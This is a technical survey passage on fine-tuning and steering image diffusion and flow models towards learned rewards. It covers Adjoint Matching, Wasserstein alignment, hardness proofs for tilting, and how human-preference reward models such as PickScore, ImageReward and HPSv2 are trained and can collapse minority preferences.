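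Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that training can converge only to the optimal push. The proof assumes that the network can represent any push and that averages over trajectories are exact. It doesn't show that training will converge.

Older adjoint methods differentiate through the fine-tuned model and the penalty as well. At the optimum these extra terms average to zero, so Adjoint Matching leaves them out. Its "lean" adjoints are much smaller, and an update takes 156 seconds instead of 204. Another older approach regresses directly onto the optimal push but needs importance weights, whose variance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

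### The 2024 experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own flow-matching model, which generates 512 × 512 images from text, with ImageReward as the reward. They compared Adjoint Matching with three other methods at roughly equal training time. DRaFT differentiates the reward through the last steps of generation (one step in DRaFT-1, all 40 in DRaFT-40). ReFL raises the reward of the clean image that the network predicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of images without using reward gradients. The scores in the table come from metrics other than ImageReward. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. All the images come from the deterministic sampler.

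| | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

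Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 ties with DRaFT-1 on HPSv2, given standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, and keeps much more diversity. It beats DRaFT-40 mostly on how well images match the prompt, since the gaps in HPSv2 and diversity are within the error. The DPO row is weak evidence about DPO as people normally use it. Here DPO learned from pairs of imperfect images that the model generated during fine-tuning, ranked by ImageReward, whereas the original method learned from carefully chosen, high-quality images.

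These results show a better trade-off between reward and diversity, but they don't show that the model learned the tilted distribution, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The model was trained with λ = 12,500, whereas Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10 with the same reward model. If the base model were equally likely to produce two images whose ImageReward scores differed by only 0.01, the exact tilt at λ = 12,500 would make the higher-scoring one exp(125) times as likely as the other. The tilted distribution would probably contain little besides variations on a few pictures for each prompt, yet the trained model kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

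The implementation also departs from the theory. The noise schedule has a small offset that avoids the infinite value at the start. The offset also deliberately allows larger pushes at the end, because this made training faster. Each update uses only half of the 40 steps, always including the last ten. The training loss is capped, and about three-quarters of the terms from the first ten steps exceed the cap, so they don't affect the network. The early steps determine an image's layout, so the cap may be one reason the model kept so much variety.

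### What has followed

Reward fine-tuning had by then split into several literatures with different derivations. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that more than a dozen of the methods, including Adjoint Matching, DRaFT, ReFL and several based on reinforcement learning, train the network towards a target of the same form:

target score = base score + γ_t × (estimate of ∇V_t)

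Some methods add a second term that keeps each update close to the previous version of the model. Otherwise, the methods differ mainly in how they estimate ∇V_t and in the weight γ_t they give it at each noise level. Estimates that use reward gradients vary little from sample to sample, but many rely on the average-prediction shortcut and so are badly biased at high noise. Estimates that use only reward values don't have this bias, but they vary widely near the end of generation.

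These methods share a form but don't all lead to the same distribution. Producing the exact tilt requires γ_t = 1 and an unbiased estimate of ∇V_t at every step. Adjoint Matching sets γ_t to 1. ReFL and DRaFT use weights that change with the noise level, and DRaFT-1 has no guidance before the last step, so they generally produce a different distribution. Lee and colleagues use their analysis to simplify existing methods. One redesign, which needs only reward values, reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for an earlier method. This is a gain in efficiency, but GenEval doesn't measure how close the model came to the tilted distribution.

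In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a method that, they state, does not produce exactly the tilted distribution. They train with the deterministic sampler, which avoids the very strong early noise. They also penalise the size of the push directly, instead of using a KL divergence, to avoid the case in which nothing changes. Each starting noise still leads to one image, and training moves that image towards a higher reward. In the two-peaked example, this would make dark images brighter, whereas the tilt makes them rarer.

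They also carry the gradient back through only the last few steps and try steeper penalties. With a penalty on the sixth power of the push, doubling the gradient makes the push only 15 percent larger, which evens out the pushes across steps. The table shows their results on FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter image model, after training with HPSv2 as the reward. Coverage measures how much of the base model's range of images the trained model can still produce.

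| | Seconds per update | HPSv2 | Diversity (LPIPS) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.290 | 0.505 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 25 | 0.458 | 0.401 | 0.080 |
| ReFL | 24 | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.047 |
| Deterministic, all 20 steps, squared penalty | 345 | 0.382 | 0.449 | 0.262 |
| Deterministic, last step, squared penalty | 32 | 0.413 | 0.448 | 0.376 |
| Deterministic, last step, sixth-power penalty | 32 | 0.470 | 0.424 | 0.139 |

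Using only the last step is more than ten times as fast as using all 20 and does better on both reward and coverage. Guo and colleagues note that errors build up when the gradient passes through many steps. The sixth-power penalty gets the highest reward but loses most of the extra coverage. Guo and colleagues also trained noisy and deterministic versions of a smaller model, with the gradient cut off after ten steps. The two had almost the same HPSv2 score (0.319 and 0.316), so removing the noise did not increase the reward there.

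All of these versions need a reward with a gradient, but the iterative tilting of Pachebat and colleagues, from December 2025, needs only reward values. To tilt by a small amount ε, it adds ε times a covariance to the score. This covariance, taken over the clean images that a noisy state could become, measures whether images in a given direction tend to have higher rewards. At the halfway state in the two-peaked example, the covariance is 0.54 at first, so a tilt of ε = 0.01 adds 0.0054 to the score. The covariance shrinks as the outputs gather in the bright group, and a hundred such tilts add a total close to the correct value of 0.35. The training states are finished images with noise added, so the calculation doesn't involve the starting noise and the initial value function bias can't arise.

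Their test adds to the doubts about how well this works in practice. The exact target is a shifted copy of the base distribution, so a model that had learned it equally well should have a similar negative log-likelihood, a measure of misfit. The base model scored 3.28 on its own data, while the fine-tuned models scored between 6.3 and 7.2, probably because the method estimates the covariance from a single sample at a time. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) independently developed essentially the same idea in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* and report results on Stable Diffusion that are competitive with other methods, so the poor fit on the small test need not mean the idea is flawed.

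Beltran-Velez and colleagues apply Adjoint Matching to a target they can check. They train a classifier to tell real images from the base model's images and use its log odds as the reward. If the classifier were perfect, this reward would be log(q(x)/p(x)), where q is the distribution of real images and p is the base model's. Tilting p with λ = 1 would then give q, so the target determines λ. Their classifier uses only the features that a pretrained network extracts, so the actual target is the distribution closest to the base model that matches real images in those features. On SiT, an ImageNet model, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62 without classifier-free guidance. FID compares whole sets of images, so this drop is better evidence than any rise in reward would be that Adjoint Matching can move a large model towards a chosen distribution.

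They also tested a seemingly easier method, training another model in the ordinary way on a tilted model's outputs. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Adjoint Matching on ImageReward, then trained a second copy on the fine-tuned model's samples. The second model's reward levelled off well below the first's.

### What training makes permanent

Fine-tuning builds one reward and one λ into the weights, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had to train a separate model for each value of λ they compared. At 156 seconds per update, one pass through their 40,000 prompts takes about 43 hours on two A100 GPUs. If users turn out to dislike something the reward favours, the developer has to correct the reward and train again.

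With steering, the developer can still adjust the reward and λ, or turn the tilt off. With a fine-tuned model, the developer can change only the ordinary sampling settings, such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise. Users can also apply classifier-free guidance, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues concede that this has no theoretical basis, because they fine-tuned only the model's prompted predictions, not its unprompted ones.

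The two approaches can also be combined. Tilting by one reward and then by another is the same as tilting once by their weighted sum, so a developer can train the model to prefer well-made images in general, then steer it toward what a particular user wants. Steering with a negative λ could in principle undo the training, but recovering images that the training has made extremely rare would take far too many samples, so a developer who may need them should keep the base model.

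## Intractable tilts and a different target: quadratic rewards and Wasserstein alignment

Each guarantee of reaching the tilted distribution has come with a condition, such as an unlimited number of particles, an error bound that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, or training that converges. Better algorithms can't remove every such condition. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026), Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi proved that no algorithm can sample from the tilt for every base distribution in time that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, even with a perfect score and a very simple reward. The proof assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

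### A reward that contains a puzzle

The reward falls with the square of the distance between a single weighted sum of an output's coordinates and a target. A reward that favors images with a particular average brightness has this form, as does −0.15(x − 2)² in the two-peaked example.

The proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two piles with equal totals. The list 3, 1, 1, 1 can be split this way. There are about 10³⁰ ways to divide 100 numbers between two piles, and the problem is NP-hard.

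To turn the puzzle into a tilt, let the base model flip d fair coins. Each coordinate of an output is +1 or −1, and its sign puts one of the numbers in the left or the right pile. The flips are independent, so a short formula gives the exact score at every noise level. The reward is

r(x) = −(d + 5) × (difference between the two totals)²

An equal split has a reward of 0. Any other split has a reward of −(d + 5) or less, because unequal whole-number totals differ by at least 1. At λ = 1, each unequal split therefore has a weight of at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are at most 2^d of them, so their combined weight is below 0.01. Equal splits come in pairs, because swapping the piles gives another equal split. If any exist, their combined weight is therefore at least 2, and the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its mass on them.

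One sample from the tilt would therefore almost certainly solve the puzzle, and adding up the two piles would confirm it. If no equal split exists, no sample can pass this check. An approximate sampler would also work, because rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes small errors. An efficient sampler for all such tilts would give an efficient algorithm for the partition problem, and through it for every problem in NP.

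The theorem applies to fine-tuning as well as steering, because training time counts towards the total. It also shows why the value function can be hard to compute. In this example, V_t depends on how many equal splits a noisy state can still lead to, and counting them requires solving the puzzle.

In *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, Bruna and Han (2024) had already pointed out that quadratic tilts of coin flips are Ising models, which physicists use to describe magnets, and that these are hard to sample from in general. Their argument used quadratics that act in many directions, whereas the new proof needs only one. They also showed that their method can sample from an Ising model if the largest and smallest curvatures of the quadratic differ by less than 1.

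### Rewards that are easy to tilt by

If the reward is linear, the exact tilt takes hardly more work than ordinary sampling. Suppose λ r(x) = v·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates with weights v. Completing the square, as in the two-peaked example, gives

tilted score at x_t = v/a_t + base score at (x_t + σ_t² v/a_t)

At each step, the sampler evaluates the network once, at a shifted input, and adds a constant vector. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* describes this as a simple result that seems to be missing from the literature. McDonald and Bartlett use closely related shifted inputs for data made of −1s and 1s, but this result holds for any bounded data.

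Linear tilts are also the building block for positive quadratics, which reward outputs for being far from the centre in either direction. Let u be a weighted sum of the coordinates, and let λ r(x) = u²/2. A formula from physics, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, states that

exp(u²/2) = average of exp(z u) over a standard normal z

Each exp(z u) is a linear tilt, so the quadratic tilt is a mixture of linear ones. The algorithm estimates the normalising constant of the linear tilt for each z on a grid. It then picks a z with probability proportional to that constant times exp(−z²/2), and draws an output from the corresponding linear tilt. For a negative quadratic, the same formula requires imaginary values of z, so the result is no longer a mixture that one can sample from.

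The grid grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the quadratic acts, so the method is practical only for a few directions. This limit is probably unavoidable, because the paper proves that the problem is hard for positive quadratics in many directions. The proof is a reduction from another NP-hard problem, dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

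Moitra and colleagues extend the method to any convex reward that depends on only a few weighted sums of the coordinates. A convex function is bowl-shaped and never drops below its tangent planes. They combine m tangent planes into a smooth function G that is never below the reward and exceeds it by at most 1 + log m. Tilting by G gives a mixture of m linear tilts, and rejection sampling then corrects for the difference between G and the reward. On average, it accepts at least one proposal in 2.7m. If the reward's slope is at most 1 and the weighted sums stay within 2 of zero, nine planes are enough for one sum, but the bound for five sums is 59,049 planes.

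Convex rewards favour extremes, whereas a preference for a particular level, such as "bright, but not too bright", calls for a hill-shaped (concave) reward. Concave rewards are the ones for which tilting can be intractable, even in a single direction.

### What the hardness result leaves open

The theorem rules out a single efficient algorithm that works for every base distribution, but a particular image model may still be easy to tilt. The two-peaked example has a reward of the same form and takes only a few lines of algebra to solve. The theorem's hard case uses coin flips as the base distribution and a reward containing a weighted sum that encodes a puzzle. Photographs are distributed differently, and no user asks for such a reward.

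The rewards in the proof are also very steep. The partition problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because with few digits one can list every total that a pile could reach. For 50 numbers of about 2⁵⁰ each, the coefficient that is 0.15 in the two-peaked example would be more than 10³³. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the steepness of the reward. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi think such an algorithm is unlikely but leave the question open. The hardness proof for positive quadratics in many directions doesn't have this gap, because it holds for rewards of moderate size.

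The negative result holds even with exact scores, so a better network would not help. The positive results also depend on exact scores, but a trained network may be inaccurate at the noisy states that a tilted sampler visits, including the shifted inputs for linear rewards. Nobody has yet worked out how much these errors matter.

### Measuring closeness by distance

The tilt is the best distribution only if KL divergence is the right measure of closeness to the base. Moitra and colleagues note that there is often no standard choice of measure, and they study Wasserstein distance as an alternative. If the base distribution p is a heap of sand to be reshaped into another distribution q, the squared Wasserstein distance W²(q, p) is the average squared distance the grains travel under the plan that makes this average smallest.

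KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can disagree sharply. Shifting a normal distribution by 0.1 gives a squared Wasserstein distance W² of 0.01, whatever the distribution's width. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats if the standard deviation is 0.7, but 50 nats if it is 0.01, because the shifted distribution then lies where the original had almost no mass. KL divergence depends on how probable the new outputs were under the base model, whereas Wasserstein distance depends on how far they are from the old ones. An output that the base model could never produce therefore makes the KL divergence infinite but adds only a finite amount to W².

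Wasserstein alignment looks for the distribution q that maximises

average of r under q − κ W²(q, p)

where κ is the penalty per unit of squared distance and plays the part that 1/λ plays for the tilt. The solution moves each base output y to

T(y) = the x that maximises r(x) − κ|x − y|²

The proof starts with a transport plan, which chooses a destination for every base output, and q is the distribution of those destinations. The objective is then the average, over all base outputs, of the reward at the destination minus κ times the squared distance travelled. No term links one output to another, so the best plan picks the best destination for each output separately. A tilt can't be found separately for each output, because making one output more likely makes others less likely, and finding the right proportions requires Z.

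If the reward is concave, finding T(y) means maximising a function with a single peak, which standard optimisation methods do efficiently. The negative quadratics that can make tilting intractable are therefore easy here. The puzzle no longer has to be solved, because the outputs don't have to be ones that the base model can produce. For example, the list 3, 1, 1, 1 with all four numbers in the left pile starts at (1, 1, 1, 1). If values between −1 and 1 are allowed and κ is small, the best move leads almost exactly to (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The two totals now balance, but only because every number is partly in each pile, whereas tilting would have to find a split that puts each number wholly in one pile.

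Convex quadratic rewards can in turn make Wasserstein alignment intractable. If a reward has a limited slope and depends on only a few weighted sums, a grid search can find the best move, whether or not the reward is convex. But a preference model such as ImageReward is a deep network that fits none of these descriptions, so the theorems don't establish that either target is tractable for it.

### The two-peaked example again

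With the reward −0.15(x − 2)² and κ = 0.15, the two terms have equal weight, so the best destination is halfway between y and 2:

T(y) = 1 + y/2

The dark peak moves from −2 to 0, and the bright peak stays at 2. Each keeps half of the mass and becomes half as wide. Moving the outputs halves their distances from 2 and so divides their rewards by four, which raises the average reward from −1.27 to −0.32. The tilt at λ = 1 reaches an average of −0.26.

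| | Base | Tilt, λ = 1 | Move, κ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the dark peak | −2 | −1.49 | 0 |
| Share of the dark peak | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Outputs with a reward above −0.1 | 38% | 70% | 49% |
| Outputs with a reward below −1 | 49% | 10% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the base (nats) | 0 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Squared Wasserstein distance from the base | 0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

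The difference in average reward doesn't show that tilting is better, because λ = 1 and κ = 0.15 are not equivalent settings. Lowering κ to 0.126 would give the move the same average reward as the tilt. Their distances from the base are more informative. The tilt is much closer to the base than the move is in KL divergence but much farther in Wasserstein distance, so which change looks drastic depends on the measure.

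Tilting gives more excellent outputs, which suits someone who will choose the best of several, while moving gives fewer bad ones, which matters more to someone who sees only one. But moving puts 48 percent of outputs between −0.7 and 0.7, a range the base model produces only 3 percent of the time. If x is brightness, these outputs might be good pictures of dusk. With real images, however, a point halfway between two good pictures often looks like a double exposure.

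### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, turn the idea of moving samples into a fine-tuning method for flow maps that can jump between any two points on the path from noise to image. They don't use the plain Wasserstein distance between finished images, because the result would be a second network that has to run after the base model. Instead, they penalise the effort of steering. The new model adds a push to the base velocity, and training maximises

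λ × average reward − ½ × average of the squared push, summed over the path

Without steering, each starting noise leads to its usual image and there is no penalty. Steering leads the noise to the image with the best balance of reward and steering effort. Mammadov and colleagues prove that this is again a transport problem, with steering effort in place of squared distance.

Guo and colleagues use a similar penalty in their deterministic version of Adjoint Matching. The transport result explains why training with such a penalty makes dark images brighter instead of rarer. The KL penalty, multiplied by the variance of the added noise, approaches the steering effort as the noise vanishes.

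Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a starting noise and jump to a noisy state at a random time t.
2. Jump from there to a random later time, and from that point to the finished image.
3. Estimate the value of the noisy state as λ times the image's reward, minus the effort still to come. The push at the later time provides the estimate of that effort.
4. Train the push at time t to match the gradient of this value.
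5. Train the long jumps to stay consistent with the new velocity.

Each noisy state leads to a single image, so the method needs no average over possible endpoints, the main difficulty with the tilt's value function. If training converges with zero error, the push is optimal. Matching the push to the gradient of the value matters in practice. When early experiments maximised the objective directly instead, training changed the long jump to raise the reward but barely changed the velocity.

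Mammadov and colleagues compare the two targets on a one-dimensional problem with an exact solution. The base is a standard normal distribution, and the reward is a smooth bump with a maximum of 1. At λ = 7, with the bump centred at 2, the average reward is 0.88 for the tilt and 0.95 for the move. With the bump at 5, where the base has almost no mass, the averages are 0.30 and 0.55. The same λ doesn't mean the same closeness to the base, since one penalty is measured in nats and the other in steering effort, and a stronger tilt would score higher. But the growing gap reflects a real difference, because the tilt has fewer high-reward outputs to reweight as the bump moves away from the base.

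The main experiment fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map called TiM-T2I, with HPSv2 as the reward. It compared the paper's method with Adjoint Matching and with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses only reward values. Each method was trained for about 48 GPU-hours.

| | Steps | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 21.06 | 0.665 | 0.426 |
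| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 21.58 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 1 | 0.347 | 22.31 | 1.069 | 0.325 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 4 | 0.401 | 22.97 | 1.383 | 0.250 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 50 | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

At 50 steps, the new model scores higher than Adjoint Matching on all three preference models, with about the same diversity. It is about as good at four steps. This is a large practical advantage, because the other two methods need a separate round of training to produce a few-step generator. However, its four-step images are about 40 percent less diverse than the base model's four-step images. Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased HPSv2 by 0.023 and reduced DreamSim diversity by 0.022.

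The results on ImageNet are more mixed. The new model had the highest HPSv2 score, 0.319 in one step and 0.330 in 250, compared with 0.243 for Adjoint Matching and 0.291 for a fine-tuned Meta Flow Map. But a one-step method called Variational Flow Maps did better on the two preference models not used in training, with 20.91 against 20.24 on PickScore and 0.860 against 0.612 on ImageReward. Both methods had a DreamSim diversity of 0.482, down from 0.790 for the one-step base model.

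Mammadov and colleagues report that, on the text-to-image task, their method reached Adjoint Matching's best HPSv2 score with 47 times less training compute, and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. These figures leave out the compute needed to make the flow map. Flow-GRPO also solves a harder problem, because it works without reward gradients. Mammadov and colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods themselves, and their own learning rate was 50 times the one they used for Adjoint Matching, which may account for some of the gap. The saving is probably real, but its size could change a lot with other settings.

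The methods in the image experiments differ in both their target and their training procedure, so the results don't show that moving samples is a better target than reweighting them. The trained models also depart from the stated objective. For images, Mammadov and colleagues rescale the reward gradient and don't backpropagate it through the flow map. In a test at 800 training steps, skipping this backpropagation gave a higher HPSv2 score than using the exact gradient (0.395 against 0.377) and more diversity. The moves were also not visually small. Starting from the same noise on ImageNet, the new method changed the composition and colours of the base model's picture, whereas Adjoint Matching stayed close to it.

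### When to reweight and when to move

If the reward is real evidence, only the tilt is correct. In the two-peaked example, when an instrument reads 2, the unknown quantity has an 11 percent chance of belonging to the lower peak. Moving the samples would put half of the probability around 0, where neither the prior nor the reading supports it. The tilt is also the only correct choice for filling in missing parts of a photograph.

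If the reward expresses a taste, there is a good case for moving outputs instead of tilting the distribution. An output can stay where it is without penalty, so none ends up with a lower reward than it started with, whereas the tilt leaves the remaining bad outputs as they were. Moving can also produce outputs in regions where the base model has almost no mass. For a user who wanted a brightness of 10, the tilt at λ = 1 put nearly all the mass in a peak centred on 3.03. Moving with κ = 0.15 would put the peaks at 4 and 6.

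However, T(y) depends only on the reward and the starting point, so the base model's probabilities have no influence on where an output ends up. This is risky because a learned reward is least reliable for outputs unlike those in its training data. Suppose the reward in the two-peaked example is 3 points too high between −0.1 and 0.1, where the base model puts only 0.2 percent of its outputs. The tilt at λ = 1 raises this share to 4 percent. The move with κ = 0.15 sends more than 99.9 percent of outputs there, including nearly all the bright ones that were already good.

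The distance penalty does protect against distant errors in the reward. With κ = 0.15, an error of 3 points can't attract an output with a reward near zero from more than about 4.5 away, whereas the tilt ignores distance. But neural networks can also make large errors when ordinary images are changed in ways people can't see, and a penalty on pixel distance hardly discourages such changes. Penalising steering effort may work better, since the base model's velocity still shapes most of the path. In the text-to-image experiment, PickScore and ImageReward rose along with HPSv2, so the gains probably don't come from an error peculiar to HPSv2, though they could still come from errors that all three preference models share.

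## PickScore, ImageReward and HPS: how people's choices become a reward

Most of the image experiments described so far used PickScore, ImageReward or an HPS model as the reward. These models were all trained on people's choices between images, so any errors they share probably come from those choices or from the method that turns them into scores.

### Where the choices come from

PickScore was trained on choices people made between images generated from their own prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app in which a user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and either clicked the better one or marked a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, repeating this until the user changed the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that the instruction was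 "Click the image you personally prefer." The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of SDXL.

ImageReward was trained on the judgments of hired annotators, who compared images made from other people's prompts. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took these prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by users of image generators. For each prompt, an annotator scored four to nine images on how well they matched the text and on fidelity, which includes beauty and correctness (a unicorn should have one horn). The annotator then ranked them from best to worst. Under the instructions for this ranking, fidelity and harmlessness usually counted for more than matching the prompt, so a beautiful image that left out part of the request could beat a clumsy one that included everything. If a prompt was unclear, annotators had to guess what its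 writer wanted.

HPSv2 also learned from hired annotators, who ranked groups of four images in the training set. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, describe the annotators of their dataset, HPD v2, as average people without training in art. The annotators considered both attractiveness and the match with the prompt, and Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, report that image quality took precedence. Many of the prompts also came from DiffusionDB, where 15 percent name the artist Greg Rutkowski and some ask for contradictory styles. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences before generating the images.

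*HPSv3* (2025) extends this dataset with images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, choices by users of the image service Midjourney, and high-quality photographs. The photographs were those that an aesthetic predictor ranked in the top 10 percent of each category, so the predictor's biases influenced the data for the new reward model.

| Dataset | Who chose | Comparisons | People judging each pair |
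|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 app users | 583,747 | 1, the prompt's writer |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 136,892 | 1 |
| HPD v2 | 57 hired annotators and checkers | 798,090 | 1 in training, 10 in testing |
| HPSv3's dataset | Mainly hired annotators | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 |

People often disagree about such comparisons. Two ImageReward annotators agreed on 65.3 percent of pairs, and two of the researchers on 71.2 percent. In HPD v2, agreement was 93 percent when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an older and weaker model, but only 65 percent when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Tilting shifts probability among the images of a single model, which are often even closer in quality, so it relies on the kind of comparison people agree on least. If people were equally divided on every pair, 65 percent agreement would mean a split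 of about 78 to 22 on each.

HPSv3 keeps only comparisons whose outcome had over 95 percent confidence. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the pairs that would show how divided people are.

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series were all in use in 2026. Mannering and colleagues list them, along with another preference model, MPS, as routine tools for guided sampling, fine-tuning, filtering datasets and evaluation. Choices people made in 2023 between images from much weaker generators therefore still help determine what newer generators produce.

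### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose image A over image B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and c is the prompt. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(reward of the chosen image − reward of the rejected image), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 people choose A, the best fit has a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Most pairs have only one recorded choice, so the network has to infer such shares from similar pairs. PickScore's training counts a tie as half a choice for each image. It also gives less weight to comparisons with common prompts, because otherwise a few popular prompts would dominate. Wu and colleagues found that prompts used more than 50 times account for 35 percent of Pick-a-Pic's examples.

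The fit doesn't determine the overall level of the reward for each prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, because people only compare images for the same prompt. This doesn't affect the tilt, but it is a problem when rewards are compared across prompts, as with the single reward floor that Zhai and colleagues set for 499 prompts. A reward of 9.66 may mean an excellent picture for one prompt and a mediocre one for another. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, which may make the levels roughly comparable, but the fit doesn't guarantee it.

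The fit also doesn't separate how much people care from how reliably they choose. Suppose two images are identical except for a faint speck, and 99 percent of people choose the clean one. The reward difference is 4.6, although nobody minds the speck much. If a change of style divides people 70 to 30, the difference is only 0.85, even if everyone feels strongly about it. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the clean image over the specked one by 99, but the odds of the more popular style over the other by only 2.3.

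A 70 percent share for A can also mean either that everyone is unsure and chooses A 70 percent of the time, or that 70 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The reward is the same in both cases, but showing everyone A would serve them all reasonably well in the first case and leave 30 percent of them dissatisfied in the second.

The published scores also differ in scale. Mannering and colleagues scored the same two generated faces with four models. The table lists their scores and adds how much a tilt at λ = 1 would favour the higher-scoring face.

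| | Higher score | Lower score | Factor at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| PickScore | 20.52 | 20.03 | 1.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| MPS | 9.23 | 7.55 | 5.4 |

PickScore multiplies the similarity between image and prompt by a learned factor before the fit, so the difference between two images' scores is the model's estimate of the log odds that people prefer one to the other. HPSv2.1's scores appear to be similarities without such a factor. If so, λ = 1 would be far too weak to reproduce people's choices.

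Despite these gaps, the rewards do capture part of what people prefer. Xu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked people to compare the picks with Stable Diffusion's ordinary images. ImageReward's picks won 73 percent of these comparisons, PickScore's 72 percent, and those of the first HPS model 67 percent. ImageReward's own scores overstated its small lead over PickScore, averaging 1.34 for its own picks and 0.70 for PickScore's.

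### Preference collapse

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer image A to image B, and the fitted reward reproduces this share exactly. Tilting multiplies the base model's odds of A against B by (7/3)^λ, so the result also depends on how often the base model makes each image.

| Share of A in the base model | Share of A at λ = 1 | Share of A at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | 97% |
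| 80% | 90% | 99.2% |

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer image A to image B. At λ = 1, the tilted model matches that split only if the base model makes both images equally often. If the base model already favours A, the tilted model produces A more often than people choose it. If the base model makes A less than 30 percent of the time, the tilted model still produces B more often, even though fewer people prefer it. A stronger tilt magnifies the majority preference. At λ = 10, the setting that Singhal and colleagues used with ImageReward, the tilt would multiply the odds of A over B by about 4,800.

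Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a language model on people's choices, and its usual objective has the reward-tilted distribution as its ideal solution. Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that the bias remains even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly, because it comes from the KL penalty, which ties the result to the base model. More data or a better reward model would therefore not remove it. They also show that replacing KL divergence with other members of its broad family, the f-divergences, does not help.

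Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Training maximises the average reward plus the entropy of the outputs, which is the average of −log q(x) under the new distribution q. The solution is

q(x) = exp(r(x)) / sum of exp(r(y)) over all outputs y

With two outputs and a reward difference of 0.85, this gives A a probability of 70 percent, regardless of the base model. In effect, it is a tilt at λ = 1 from a uniform base distribution over all possible outputs.

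Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, just as nearly all possible arrays of pixels are static, so Xiao and colleagues restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. This brings back some dependence on a model of what text looks like. Compared with standard training, this version reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution that the reward implies from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the method aims to reduce exactly this divergence, so the lower values don't show that people would prefer the results.

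The remedy also depends on what counts as a separate output. Suppose the model can make ten nearly identical versions of A and only one of B. If each version of A has the same reward as before, preference matching gives A a total of 96 percent, although people's preference between the two kinds of image hasn't changed. For images, "matching people's choices" has no definite meaning until someone decides which differences make two images separate outputs.

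Another possible reply is that a generator need not match choice shares. Suppose 70 percent of users want A, 30 percent want B, and each receives one image. Giving everyone A satisfies 70 percent of them, while giving A to a random 70 percent and B to the rest satisfies only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the 30 percent chose B by mistake and would choose A on a second look, matching the shares also reproduces their mistakes.

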